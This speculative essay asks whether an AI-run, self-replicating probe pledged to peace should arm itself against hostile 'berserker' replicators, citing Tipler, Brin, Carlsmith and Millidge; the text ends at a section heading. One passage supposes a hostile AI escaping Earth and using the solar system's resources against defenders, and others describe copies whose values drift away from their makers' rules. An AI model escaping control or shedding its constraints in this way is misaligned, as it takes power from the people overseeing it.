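# Should a peaceful self-replicating probe carry weapons against hostile replicators?

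## What a pledged seed is and what berserkers are

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and sends the copies on to other stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea matters to the search for extraterrestrial life because a single launch could in principle fill a galaxy with probes. It also raises a strategic problem, because probes from different makers could meet.

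A seed is a probe run by an AI that carries its makers' goals and can build a civilization where it lands. A pledged seed also follows a rule that neither it nor any of its copies will ever attack another civilization. In one hypothetical case, a pledged seed reaches a lifeless star system and begins to mine an asteroid belt. Some decades later, its telescopes detect a second replicator at a neighbouring star, which is taking a moon apart and answers no signals. This may be a survey machine that does not recognise the signals, or it may be a berserker, a self-replicating machine that destroys or consumes whatever life, civilizations or probes it meets. If it is a berserker, the seed may not survive without weapons. But ten light-years away in another direction lives a rival, an expanding civilization that knows of the pledge. If the seed arms itself, the rival will see the weapons ten years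 later and have to decide how far to trust the pledge.

### How one launch could fill a galaxy

Von Neumann's scheme has a constructor, a set of instructions and a copier. The constructor reads the instructions and builds a second constructor and copier from raw parts. The copier then duplicates the instructions and places the duplicate in the new machine, which can repeat the process. Von Neumann never applied this to spaceflight, as Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out. The physicist Frank Tipler did, in his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. His probe would carry a universal constructor, which he described as "capable of making any device, given the construction materials and a construction program" (quoted in Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes*). On arrival, the probe would copy itself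 and launch the copies toward the nearest stars, where they would do the same.

The makers pay for only a few probes, enough to be confident that one will reproduce in another system. Every later copy costs them nothing. A Centauri Dreams article gives Tipler's estimate that probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years, a small fraction of the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years. Since no such probe has turned up in the solar system, Tipler concluded that nobody had ever launched one and that no other technological civilization exists in the galaxy.

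Michael Hart had made a similar argument in 1975 without the self-copying machines. According to Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Hart began from the fact that no extraterrestrials are on Earth now and allowed four possible explanations: interstellar travel is impossible, every civilization chooses not to explore, explorers have not arrived yet, or they came and left. Ellery, an engineer who sides with Tipler, thinks the second explanation fails because a sociological reason cannot hold for every civilization at every time, and one exception is enough to refute it.

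In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters printed in Physics Today in March 1982 with Tipler's reply, the radio astronomer Frank Drake calculated that a probe of hundreds of tons moving at a tenth of light speed would need about 10²² joules, which he equated to a century of total American energy production. Tipler answered that a slow probe using existing rocket technology would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars, assuming that fuel makes up most of the cost and is as expensive as gasoline. Another correspondent, Jonathan Katz, doubted that anyone would ever know how to build the machine, and thought existing machines were no closer to reproducing themselves than an abacus. Forty years later, Ellery points to 3D-printed electric motors and calls the technology imminent. Printing a motor is still far from building a factory that makes motors, computers and another factory, so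 the feasibility of a seed remains an assumption, though a less fanciful one than in 1982.

Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a different objection in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They granted that the machines might be possible but argued that no prudent civilization would build them. According to Centauri Dreams, they compared the probes to a virus. Copies that spread unchecked would consume a large share of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger every species in their path, including their makers, so any civilization able to build them would see that doing so was suicidal. The absence of probes would then reflect good sense and wouldn't indicate how many civilizations exist. Much of Sagan and Newman's alarm depends on their assuming a much higher rate of replication than Tipler had.

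Their reply has the weakness Ellery finds in all sociological explanations, because it works only if every civilization is prudent. If careful civilizations mostly don't launch replicators, the ones already travelling come disproportionately from makers who were careless or had a purpose that outweighed the danger, so a seed should not expect the replicators it meets to resemble itself.

### Berserkers in fiction and in the literature on the Great Silence

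The word "berserker" comes from Fred Saberhagen, an American writer who began publishing his berserker stories in 1963. His berserkers are automated warships built during an ancient war between two species, with orders to destroy all life. They outlasted both species and kept following those orders.

David Brin, a scientist and novelist, brought the idea into the scientific literature with *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983). He started from the same puzzle as Tipler: if travel between stars is possible even at modest speeds, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should be everywhere, but there is no sign of them. The Drake equation estimates the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy as a product of factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of planets with life, and the average lifetime of a technological culture, L. Brin grouped the possible explanations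 by the factor each one affects. Self-replicating probes could raise or lower L. *The 'Great Silence'*, a set of lecture notes on Brin's paper, describes friendly probes that seek out other species and help them, which would raise L, and "deadly probes" that would lower it.

In the notes' example, one species in ten thousand is paranoid or xenophobic. One such species is enough because its machines copy themselves, the same reason one launch was enough in Tipler's argument. Young civilizations would then die soon after discovering radio, and the sky would be quiet even if life were common and starflight practical. Many competing hypotheses also fit the silence, so it is only weak evidence that berserkers exist.

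Two accounts of where berserkers come from recur in this literature. *Xenology*, Brin's essay for general readers, describes Saberhagen's berserkers as machines that a civilization releases by accident. Brin credits the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford with the deliberate version, in which a paranoid species that wants no competitors fills the galaxy with autonomous probes. The probes listen for new radio traffic, which shows that intelligence has arisen somewhere, and the nearest ones home in on the signal and bomb its source.

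Benford also described how a berserker could arise without any hostile intention. In his letter to Physics Today, he argued that self-reproducing machines will mutate as living things do, because no template guarantees a faithful copy and cosmic rays steadily alter the instructions. A line of probes might change its motivations, start to compete with its makers for raw materials, or return home to destroy the biosphere that produced it. Three other correspondents, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, thought the machines would turn on each other first. Another probe is a richer and more convenient source of refined material than an asteroid, and only a recognition rule in the instructions stops one machine from eating another. When copying errors break that rule, the machines start to cannibalize each other. The Nadjs added that perfectly faithful copying would take infinite energy. Even if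 they are right, a designer needs only an error rate low enough for the number of copies the line will ever make.

What a seed would face depends on how the berserker originated. A species that builds berserkers on purpose will presumably give them weapons, a way to find targets and some protection against copying errors. A berserker that arises by error starts with whatever its parent carried. The descendant of an unarmed survey probe has mining tools and an engine, while the descendant of an armed seed also has weapons, the seed's appearance and perhaps its recognition signals. Arming every copy of a peaceful seed therefore increases the damage a corrupted copy could do.

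Designers have proposed some restraints. Benford expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes a cap that Ellery borrowed from biology. The body's cells divide only a limited number of times, and a line of probes could likewise carry a counter that ends its reproduction after a set number of generations. But the counter is part of the instructions, and if it failed in one line, that line would keep multiplying after the others had stopped. Redundant counters would make this failure rarer.

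### Why a berserker differs from a rival

The seed can change a rival's behavior by what it says, offers or threatens, but it cannot change a berserker's. A rival may still be hostile, and may be far more dangerous than a berserker. Deterrence works by making an attacker lose more than it gains, so it needs an opponent that weighs its losses and wants to avoid them. Reassurance needs an opponent whose conduct depends on what it believes about the seed's intentions, and trade needs one that wants something short of the seed's destruction. A berserker meets none of these conditions. It may calculate very well, and may retreat from a stronger force in order to return with more copies, but there is no settlement it would prefer to continuing its attacks. The seed can escape it, hide from it, outlast it or destroy it.

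The word "berserker" does not always have this meaning. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes a "Berserker strategy" that civilizations adopt out of fear. He derives this strategy from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. If two civilizations play once, knowing nothing about each other, each has reason to destroy the other. If they meet repeatedly, each can reward restraint and punish aggression, so cooperation can become the better choice. A civilization that attacks because of the single-game reasoning is still a rival in the sense used here, because a longer game or better information would give it reason to stop.

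A maker and its machine can also fall into different categories. A paranoid species still deciding whether to launch berserkers is a rival, and a credible threat or reassurance might dissuade it. Once launched, the probes will carry on even if the species repents or dies out. The categories are also hard to tell apart from a distance. A machine that dismantles a moon and answers no signals could be a cautious rival's probe, a berserker or a seed with a broken receiver, and the right response to one could be disastrous with another.

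### The pledge, the security dilemma and dual-use

The pledge is a rule against attacking other civilizations, built into the design of the seed and every copy it makes. The rule allows the seed to destroy a berserker, which is a machine with no civilization to protect, so a pledged seed can carry weapons without breaking the pledge. A rival has two reasons to doubt the pledge. The makers may have lied or left a hidden exception in the rule. They may also have been sincere, but the copying errors that worried Benford may have removed the rule from some later generation. Openness about the original design helps with the first doubt but much less with the second, because the machine the rival meets may no longer match that design.

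The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the theory in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe. One state arms because it fears attack. Its neighbour sees the arms but cannot read the intentions behind them, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as confirmation of its fear. Both can end up poorer and in greater danger although neither wanted a war. Jervis held that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The dilemma can arise between the seed and a rival, but not between the seed and a berserker, which attacks armed and unarmed targets alike. Distance makes the dilemma worse. At ten light-years, a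 question and its answer take twenty years, and one side may finish arming before the other side's explanation arrives.

Dual-use technology can serve attack as well as defense or civilian work. Much of a seed is dual-use even without weapons. In the exchange in Physics Today, Tipler's preferred engine for a fast probe runs on a series of thermonuclear explosions, and he agreed with Drake that a thousand-ton probe at a tenth of light speed carries about 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy, on the order of a hundred thousand one-megaton bombs. Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a self-reproducing probe, which Ellery summarises, lands a 450-tonne plant with excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory and assembly robots, and the plant then grows to full capacity on local material. Such a plant could make weapons as readily as probes. The rival will therefore know that even an unarmed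 seed is not harmless.

### Two halves of one question

Whether the seed needs arms depends on whether berserkers exist and whether weapons would save a seed from one when flight, concealment and spare copies would not. Whether arms would weaken the rival's belief in the seed's pledge depends on what the rival could already infer from the engine and the factory, and on what a visible weapon adds. If the seed doesn't need arms, it should leave them off even if they would reduce trust very little. If arms would not reduce trust, it is prudent to carry them against even a small chance of berserkers. The choice is difficult when the seed needs arms but carrying them would reduce trust, because a rival that stops believing the pledge may decide to strike first.

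No published work appears to treat the combination of a pledge, a berserker and a watching rival. Ellery discusses probes as a defensive way for a frightened civilization to gather military intelligence, but not whether a rival would believe a promise carried by an armed probe. The argument draws on work about self-replicating probes, war in space, and international relations among states that also could not read each other's intentions.

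## The case for arming a peaceful seed

A peaceful seed cannot negotiate with a berserker, so if the two meet, the outcome depends on what each is able and willing to do. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked more generally whether agents with good values can hold their own, over the very long run, against agents that care about something else. He argued that even if someone solved the technical problem of making an AI pursue its makers' values, a civilization could still lose because of what it values.

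### What a peaceful civilization can copy

The hopeful view rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever another agent does to gain power. Carlsmith's example pits a utilitarian against a paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in AI safety whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both need matter, energy and security, and both would get them in the same way. They differ only in what they eventually do with them. If the paperclip maximizer starts with 1 percent of all resources, everyone else can divide into 99 groups with 1 percent each and copy its methods. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with the same share, which leaves the paperclip maximizer with about 1 percent.

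The symmetry breaks when one side will do things that the other has reason to avoid. Carlsmith's main example is the locust, his word for an agent that values only growth and consuming resources. Suppose a fleet could travel 1 percent faster to the next galaxy by burning up the one it has just reached. A locust would do it, but a paperclip maximizer would refuse because a burned galaxy yields no paperclips. Carlsmith leaves open the physical question of whether burning that much would make a fleet faster. If it would, locusts reach new territory first, and anyone who wants to use the territory can't copy them without destroying what they came for.

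A locust that consumes other civilizations as it grows is a berserker, but many berserkers are not locusts. Saberhagen's warships, for example, are built to destroy life, and growth is not their goal. Because a locust is built to grow, it may pass over a defended system while there are undefended ones nearby. This protects the seed only for a while, since the locust can be expected to return when the undefended systems run out. Weapons will not deter a machine built to kill even temporarily, so they help against it only if they destroy it.

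### Arms races with rivals and with locusts

When two ordinary rivals arm against each other, both would rather have kept small arsenals and spent the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because neither side wants the race, so they can agree to stop it if each can make lasting commitments that the other believes. He hopes better technology will make such commitments easier.

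A small model gives an idea of what an agreement is worth. Two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. One spends an amount *a* of what it owns on the contest, the other spends *b*, and the second galaxy divides in proportion to their spending. The first party ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

galaxies, and the other party's total has the same form. Each does best, given what the other spends, when both spend 0.25. They then share the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. Had they agreed to share it without a contest, each would have finished with 1.

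If the second party is instead a locust that spends everything it has, *b* is 0.5 and the first party does best by spending about 0.21. It wins 29 percent of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.59 galaxies, while the locust takes the other 71 percent. The two can't reach an agreement, because the locust doesn't regard its spending as a loss. The first party does care about what it has left, so it spends even less than it would against a rival, since beyond 0.21 each extra unit it spends wins less than a unit in return.

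The model assumes that a unit of resources does as much for an attacker as for a defender. If defense takes far fewer resources than attack, the locust's advantage shrinks. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident that it does, and he warns that if it doesn't, peaceful civilizations may have to build large arsenals because locusts will. Showing restraint in the hope that the other side will follow makes sense with a rival, but with a locust it is like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that always defects.

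Carlsmith's remedy is to stop locusts from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. He finds this frightening because it could require a great deal of central control over what kinds of agents anyone may create. A civilization could also impose this control only on its own members, not on a species a thousand light-years away.

### The pledge as a handicap

Carlsmith also lists moral constraints among the ways strategy-stealing can fail, since a party that will not lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that will. The pledge is such a constraint because it binds the seed but not the berserker.

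The pledge permits a seed to fight berserkers, so its handicap comes mostly from limits on what it may do before and around the fight. It cannot strike a paranoid species that is about to launch berserkers, because that species is a civilization. It cannot take a rival's material, while a berserker can use anyone's. It must identify an approaching machine before firing, which a berserker doesn't need to do. If berserkers have settled among a rival's habitats, the seed may be unable to destroy them without hitting the rival. The seed must also spend effort keeping the pledge intact from copy to copy. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't care whether their descendants share their values avoid this effort. Once a seed has begun to build a civilization, it also has something fragile to protect, which a berserker does not.

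Supporters of arming conclude that a peaceful seed should carry weapons because they are among the few advantages of a berserker that the seed can copy without breaking its pledge. The pledge already rules out many other options, and going unarmed would add a handicap that it doesn't require.

Taken alone, this reasoning would also justify dropping the pledge, which the makers keep because they think the trust of rivals is worth more than the freedom to attack. Leaving off weapons might earn trust too. So the argument shows that going unarmed is a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage is too great. Carlsmith also conceded, when a questioner pressed him, that he could pick whichever opponent made good values look weak. Some bad agents will have handicaps too. For example, a berserker that must destroy every living thing it finds cannot bypass a well-defended target to save its strength.

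### Replicators that get inside the defenses

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay on war between galaxy-spanning civilizations, which Rob Wiblin retold in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagines a civilization that controls all of Andromeda attacking one that controls the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Both have every technology that known physics allows, and neither can travel faster than light. He thinks a prepared defender has the advantage at such distances, mainly because the attacker must use resources to cross them. But his defender is heavily armed, and much of its weaponry is for dealing with self-replicating probes.

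The attack he describes begins long before any probe lands. The attacker spends millions of years mapping the other galaxy's industry and defenses. It then bombards the galaxy for millions more, firing lasers at everything on a predictable orbit and timing waves of projectiles moving at a large fraction of light speed to arrive at the same moment. The early targets include the sensors and defensive lasers, because each one lost makes the next wave harder to stop.

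Once there are gaps in the defenses, the attacker sends small von Neumann probes through them. A probe has to slow down to land, and its braking exhaust gives it away, so it needs a region where nobody is left to see it. There it can use the metal-rich wreckage of the defender's industry to copy itself. It surveys the galaxy at close range and sends its copies to other damaged regions. In time the copies build power plants and then beam weapons. These lasers can hit much more than lasers in Andromeda can, because they aim with information that is hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions. The probes can also knock out defensive stations just before the next wave of projectiles arrives. Millidge compares the result to an infection, and Wiblin calls it the attacker's ideal long game.

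Millidge's defender therefore tries to destroy every foreign replicator as soon as it starts gathering material. This takes sensors that can notice any appreciable use of mass or energy anywhere in the galaxy, lasers whose fields of fire overlap, and fleets that can reach whatever the lasers miss. Keeping such a watch is fairly easy in peacetime, but as Wiblin stresses, it is hard to keep it working almost perfectly under enemy fire, so the defender needs many more sensors and lasers than it otherwise would.

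A defender must act early because replicators multiply exponentially. Suppose, using invented figures, that a berserker doubles its numbers every ten years and that the defender can destroy a hundred machines a year. At about 1,400 machines, the berserker replaces its losses as fast as it suffers them. A single undisturbed machine reaches that number in a little over a century. Until then, the defender can wipe out the infestation with the weapons it has, but afterwards it falls further behind every year unless its arsenal grows too. Ten times the firepower would give the defender only about 33 more years, because the berserker multiplies tenfold in that time.

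Unlike a galaxy-spanning civilization, a seed starts as one spacecraft and a factory, with no sensor network or fleet. In some respects its position is worse than that of Millidge's defender, which makes weapons more urgent. A berserker could reach it without crossing the space between galaxies, and could find an unwatched, lifeless system rich in metal without breaking through any defenses. Millidge thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. He also expects any wars to come early in a galaxy's settlement, when several colonizers arrive at about the same time, and a seed would be travelling during that period.

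To an established civilization, an arriving seed is a foreign replicator that has started gathering material. If that civilization followed Millidge's advice, it would destroy the seed on sight, whether or not the seed was armed.

### Defenders who stay at home

Weapons require industry, which requires material. A defender that settles only one system leaves the material everywhere else to potential attackers. If an attacker's territory grows to ten times the width of the defender's, it contains roughly a thousand times as many stars, and better laser design can't make up for that difference. A defender must therefore use enough resources to beat any weapon an enemy could build from what the defender leaves unused. It must also develop enough technology to beat whatever an enemy could invent first.

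Governments and armies that use AI systems to guard Earth may have no mandate, or no wish, to colonize space. If a hostile AI escapes from Earth, it can use the rest of the solar system. It might eventually build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or steer a large asteroid into it, and defenders confined to Earth could do little about either. A huge structure in space is easy to damage, so a cheap projectile might wreck the laser before the attacker finished it, but only if the defenders noticed the construction in time and had something to fire. In the long run, an attacker could collect far more energy around the sun than is available on one planet.

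*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* describes a selection effect that supports the same conclusion. Agents who value space colonization more will expand more, so over time they will hold more of the territory. The strength of this effect is disputed. Wiblin adds that if established civilizations are hard to dislodge, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and a few million years of settlement could determine permanently who owns what. A seed that holds back during those years may have no room left to expand.

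On this view, the seed's line must spread as well as arm itself. The pledge allows it to spread to lifeless systems, since they belong to nobody. But expansion weakens some of the safeguards against the seed producing berserkers itself. Ellery's generation counter would limit the defender but not the attacker. A line that spreads without limit makes more copies, and therefore more copying errors. The selection effect also works within the line. A corrupted copy that has lost its restraint and multiplies faster than its siblings will in time outnumber them, so a defender that expands to keep locusts out must also avoid producing them. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* predicts that selection will be much stronger within a civilization whose values can still change than between civilizations.

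### Full-grown locusts and an empty sky

At the end of Carlsmith's talk, an audience member asked what happens to a civilization that limits competition at home and then meets aliens who never did. Carlsmith answered that if those aliens were full-grown power-maximizers, the civilization would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. This is a serious objection to arming a seed, because if weapons can't save it from a mature locust civilization, they may add mass and reduce trust for no benefit.

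The objection holds for mature opponents, which a seed should not prepare to fight. But a berserker may also be a single lander that arrived last year, or a stray line of mining machines with faulty instructions. Carlsmith expects the most dangerous locusts to be superintelligent, but he allows that a simple, mindless blight could also spread, at least until it met something clever. He also doubts that agents can be ranked on one scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Weapons are worth carrying for the encounters they would decide. If one seed in a hundred ever meets a berserker, and modest weapons decide one such meeting in ten, arming seeds saves one in a thousand. It also saves whatever that berserker would have gone on to destroy, which could be many systems.

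One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was too worried about locusts. The commenter put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, in which case locusts could not take much from anyone who had settled first. But that advantage only helps defenders who have prepared, so a seed with no weapons could not use it. If defense takes few resources, that is a reason to carry some weapons. The commenter also accepted that precautions make sense while the question is open.

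Carlsmith suspects that there are no aliens within reach. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see none is that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. If he is right, a seed has no alien berserkers to fear and no rivals whose trust it could lose, so weapons would do little good or harm.

Weapons would not be quite harmless in an empty galaxy, because a corrupted copy of an armed seed is also armed, and such copies are the only berserkers possible there. The healthy copies could use their own weapons to destroy a corrupted one, and they will greatly outnumber it as long as errors are rare. But they are spread over many light-years, so they may learn of the fault decades late. The case for arming is weakest in an empty galaxy and strongest in one where berserkers are common enough to meet and mostly still small.

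### What modest weapons can do

A new seed can spare little mass for defense. Each kilogram of laser is a kilogram less of mining equipment, and a seed that grows more slowly will be weaker later on. The doubling figures suggest that sensors should come before lasers, because extra firepower gains little time, whereas finding the enemy early can decide the outcome. A telescope array that can spot a braking exhaust or an unexplained warm patch on an asteroid lets the seed attack while there are only one or two machines to destroy, when even a weak laser is enough.

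On the same figures, the seed cannot hunt berserkers around other stars. If one lands ten light-years away, the seed won't see it for ten years, and a ship moving at a tenth of light speed needs another hundred to get there. By then, on the assumptions above, the berserker will have multiplied too far for a hundred kills a year to stop it. The seed can therefore hope to guard only its own system. Of everything in Millidge's doctrine, the fleets are the easiest to give up, except for a few short-range craft to reach machines hidden behind a moon or under rock.

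The seed is too late to attack the replicator that is taking a moon apart at a neighbouring star, because a machine that can do that has had decades or centuries to multiply. The seed can still watch for the probes that the replicator sends out, and try to destroy each one as it brakes or soon after it lands. It can also radio a warning to its sister seeds so that they begin to watch too. If the replicator sends a few probes at a time, a modest defence may hold for a long while. If it sends thousands, the seed's lasers may at best delay them long enough for the seed to launch some copies of itself in other directions.

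## The case for surviving without weapons

A lightly armed seed facing thousands of incoming probes can at best get some copies of itself away. Its designers could plan for that from the start, leave out the lasers and use the mass for more copies. This approach, called passive defense, makes the seed hard to find, hard to hit and easy to replace, so it never has to win a fight. The seed would scatter into many small habitats, move at random, keep cold reserves in hiding, and flee outward.

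Armed forces already think this way about satellites. The Space Review describes a 2015 white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense that lists distribution, proliferation and deception among its measures for surviving an attack. An article in Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit toward the defender. But a berserker can make more of itself, unlike the enemy those satellites face, which has a limited stock of missiles.

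### Scattering, moving and going cold

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) gives the fullest account of a civilization that lives this way. The defender draws the hydrogen out of stars and shares it among billions of habitats, rather than gathering around the stars themselves, because an enemy can predict their positions for millions of years. Each habitat carries enough fusion fuel to last billions of years and shifts its orbit at irregular intervals. The defender treats anything that has to stay in place, such as a power plant at a black hole, as expendable.

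Random movement works because a distant attacker aims with old information. Suppose a habitat can change its velocity by one kilometre per second in any direction, and the attacker's laser covers a spot 1,000 kilometres across. An attacker in Andromeda sees the habitat as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then the habitat could be 17 light-years from its predicted position, and covering every place it might be would take about 10²³ shots. From a star ten light-years away, the delay is 20 years and the attacker would need 1.6 trillion shots. From one light-hour away, inside the same system, about 200 would be enough. Random movement therefore protects well against distant lasers but poorly against a berserker that has already landed nearby.

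It also does little against anything that can steer. Millidge notes that relativistic projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, and so can a berserker's probes. The defender he describes stops both with lasers and keeps the means to strike back. A seed that adopts only the passive half of his doctrine has to rely on distance, concealment and numbers instead of lasers.

A running factory is hard to hide because it gives off heat. Millidge's defender therefore leaves spare industry switched off on obscure orbits, for millions of years if necessary. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Millidge, 2026), which deals with probes sent to other galaxies, describes a design for machines that could last that long. The slow decay of uranium would supply them with milliwatts of power. A small reactor would start up for repairs, and the probe would make spare parts from stored raw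 material. A seed could bury similar machines in comets. They would still have to move now and then, since a patient searcher eventually checks every hiding place, and each move produces heat that someone may notice.

Millidge names three drawbacks of living like this. Changing course uses propellant. Scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than Dyson spheres, the swarms of collectors that a less cautious civilization would build around its stars. Communication is also slower, since two habitats a light-hour apart wait two hours for each reply. This matters a great deal to a civilization run by AI, because the fastest and most powerful minds need densely packed computers. The defender has to accept these drawbacks even in peacetime, because a laser gives no warning and so leaves no time to scatter.

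An unsigned web critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that scattered habitats radiate as much waste heat as clustered ones. The total is the same, but Millidge does not claim to hide it. In his scenario the heat is spread evenly across the galaxy, so an enemy can tell that somebody lives there but not where to aim. Scattering protects a young seed less, because its habitats all circle one star, and a berserker that knows which star to visit can do the rest of the search on arrival.

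### Staying ahead of the predators

The case for fleeing rests on a geometric argument from Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand had argued in 2005 that mutant probes would prey on healthy ones and halt their exploration. Wiley replied that predators on Earth limit their prey because they can catch it. Exploring probes would be harder to catch because, unlike prey animals, they spend almost all their time moving outward from a single point, with little rest.

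Suppose healthy probes spread from home at an average speed *v*, so that after a time *t* they fill a disk of radius *vt*. At time *s* a predator appears at distance *d* from home, and its descendants also spread at speed *v*. In the direction where they are closest to the front, they have reached a distance of *d* + *v*(*t* − *s*) from home, and the gap between them and the front is

*vt* − [*d* + *v*(*t* − *s*)] = *vs* − *d*.

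The gap does not depend on *t*, so it never closes. It is wider on the opposite side of home, at *vs* + *d*. Wiley takes 0.05 of light speed as a realistic average for ships that fly at twice that speed and stop at each star for about as long as they fly. If a predator appears 100,000 years after the launch and 2,000 light-years from home, the front is already 5,000 light-years out. The predators stay 3,000 light-years behind it on their side of home and 7,000 on the other.

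This assumes that predators fly no faster than their prey, that they must stop just as long to copy themselves, and that probes can only catch each other inside star systems. A small speed advantage would matter little. Predators that spread 1 percent faster would need six million years to close the 3,000 light-years, and by then the front would have travelled three times the width of the galaxy. Shorter stops would matter more. Stops take up half the time, so predators that stop for half as long would reach the front in 180,000 years. Wiley accepts that predators that copy themselves less often could catch up, but only in one direction, because the prey is spread out all around them.

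A galaxy has an edge, however, and probes that reach it can go no further. Wiley concedes that perfectly lethal predators would then wipe out perfectly defenseless prey, but he asks why anyone should assume the prey is defenseless. An unarmed seed is close to defenseless. Predators that appear near the front can also cut off the territory beyond them, and if enough appear on all sides, they can pen the healthy probes in. Long-run simulations disagree about the outcome. Prey probes persist in large numbers in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), but mutants drive the originals extinct in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022).

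The argument applies only to probes at the expansion front. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) point out in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* that probes that linger in explored territory are open to attack. This includes a seed that stops to build a civilization. The argument also does not cover alien berserkers, which may already be ahead of the front in whatever direction the seed flees.

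Other galaxies would offer a more lasting refuge. Millidge estimates that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts roughly one more galaxy beyond anyone's reach each year. A copy that leaves early enough can therefore settle in a galaxy that pursuers leaving later from the same place can never reach. But the probes he proposes travel at 0.9 of light speed, and their launcher may be hundreds of times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. He would send 100 to 1,000 of them to each galaxy because he expects most to fail on the way. A young seed has one factory and a slow engine. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach only about a thousandth of the volume open to a probe travelling near light speed.

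### How many spare copies are enough

The seed's line can outlive any particular copy. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many copies something needs in order to last forever when every copy can fail. In each period, every copy has a chance *q* of dying, independently of the others, and the survivors then restore the stock to a planned number *n*(*t*). The line ends in period *t* only if all the copies die together, which has probability *q*^*n*(*t*). The chance of lasting forever is the product

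(1 − *q*^*n*(1)) × (1 − *q*^*n*(2)) × (1 − *q*^*n*(3)) × …

If the stock stays at a fixed size, each factor is the same number below 1 and the product shrinks to zero, so the line will eventually die out. The product stays above zero if there is always at least one copy and the sum of *q*^*n*(*t*) over all periods is finite. Logarithmic growth is enough for this. If *n*(*t*) = *c* ln *t*, where ln is the natural logarithm, then

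*q*^(*c* ln *t*) = *t*^(−*c* ln(1/*q*)),

and the sum is finite when *c* ln(1/*q*) is greater than 1. In practice the line rounds the number up and starts with at least one copy.

Long survival takes few copies. Suppose each period lasts 1,000 years, which gives replacements time to travel, and half of all copies die in each period. A line that keeps 20 copies has about a 60 percent chance of dying out within a billion years. With 30 copies the chance is about one in a thousand, and with 40 it is about one in a million. If the line instead starts with 20 copies and grows to 20 + 2 ln *t* by period *t*, its chance of ever dying out is about three in a million, and it needs 48 copies after a billion years.

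These figures depend on the copies dying independently. Communications of the ACM likewise advises keeping copies of digital archives in separate "failure domains" so that one disaster cannot reach them all. More copies can make up for some correlation. In an example from Sandberg and Armstrong, the line needs about ten times as many if nine-tenths of them share a single fate. But no number of copies is enough against a cause that can kill them all at once and does not become less likely as they multiply. If such a cause has a one in a thousand chance of striking in each thousand-year period, the line's expected lifetime is at most a million years, whether it has 40 copies or 40 billion. Sandberg and Armstrong think such shared risks will dominate in reality.

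A hunter that finds one copy endangers the others, because it has learned what to look for and may find their positions in the copy's memory. The hunter also multiplies, so *q* rises with time, and it rises faster if the hunter can consume factories that the seed has abandoned.

The seed can vary its copies' designs and hiding places, and store no copy's location in any other. But the calculation requires survivors to detect and replace losses, which they cannot do without knowing where the other copies are. They could instead reproduce at a fixed rate. A line that only replaces its losses on average will then eventually die out by chance, while one that more than replaces them will grow exponentially for as long as it survives. Instead of a stock of a few dozen copies, the seed would then have produced the unchecked multiplication that alarmed Sagan and Newman.

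### The lineage and what it built

Even if the line survives, most of what it builds may be destroyed. If half of all sites die every 1,000 years, a given settlement lasts 2,000 years on average, although the line itself is almost immortal. A copy that wakes inside a comet can start again with the makers' goals and plans. But the inhabitants of the lost settlement are dead, unless they were software with backups elsewhere, and even those lose everything since the last backup. A line that always retreats also loses its territory and any material that berserkers consumed there.

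How much this counts against passive defense depends on what the makers wanted. A seed built to explore or carry knowledge can lose sites and still succeed. If it is meant to found worlds where people live, it will create people it cannot protect, which is a strong reason to delay settlement until it has searched the neighbourhood for berserkers. An unarmed seed also leaves the berserker free to attack whoever comes next. It can radio them a warning, but the signal may reveal the seed's position.

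### How a hidden seed looks to a rival

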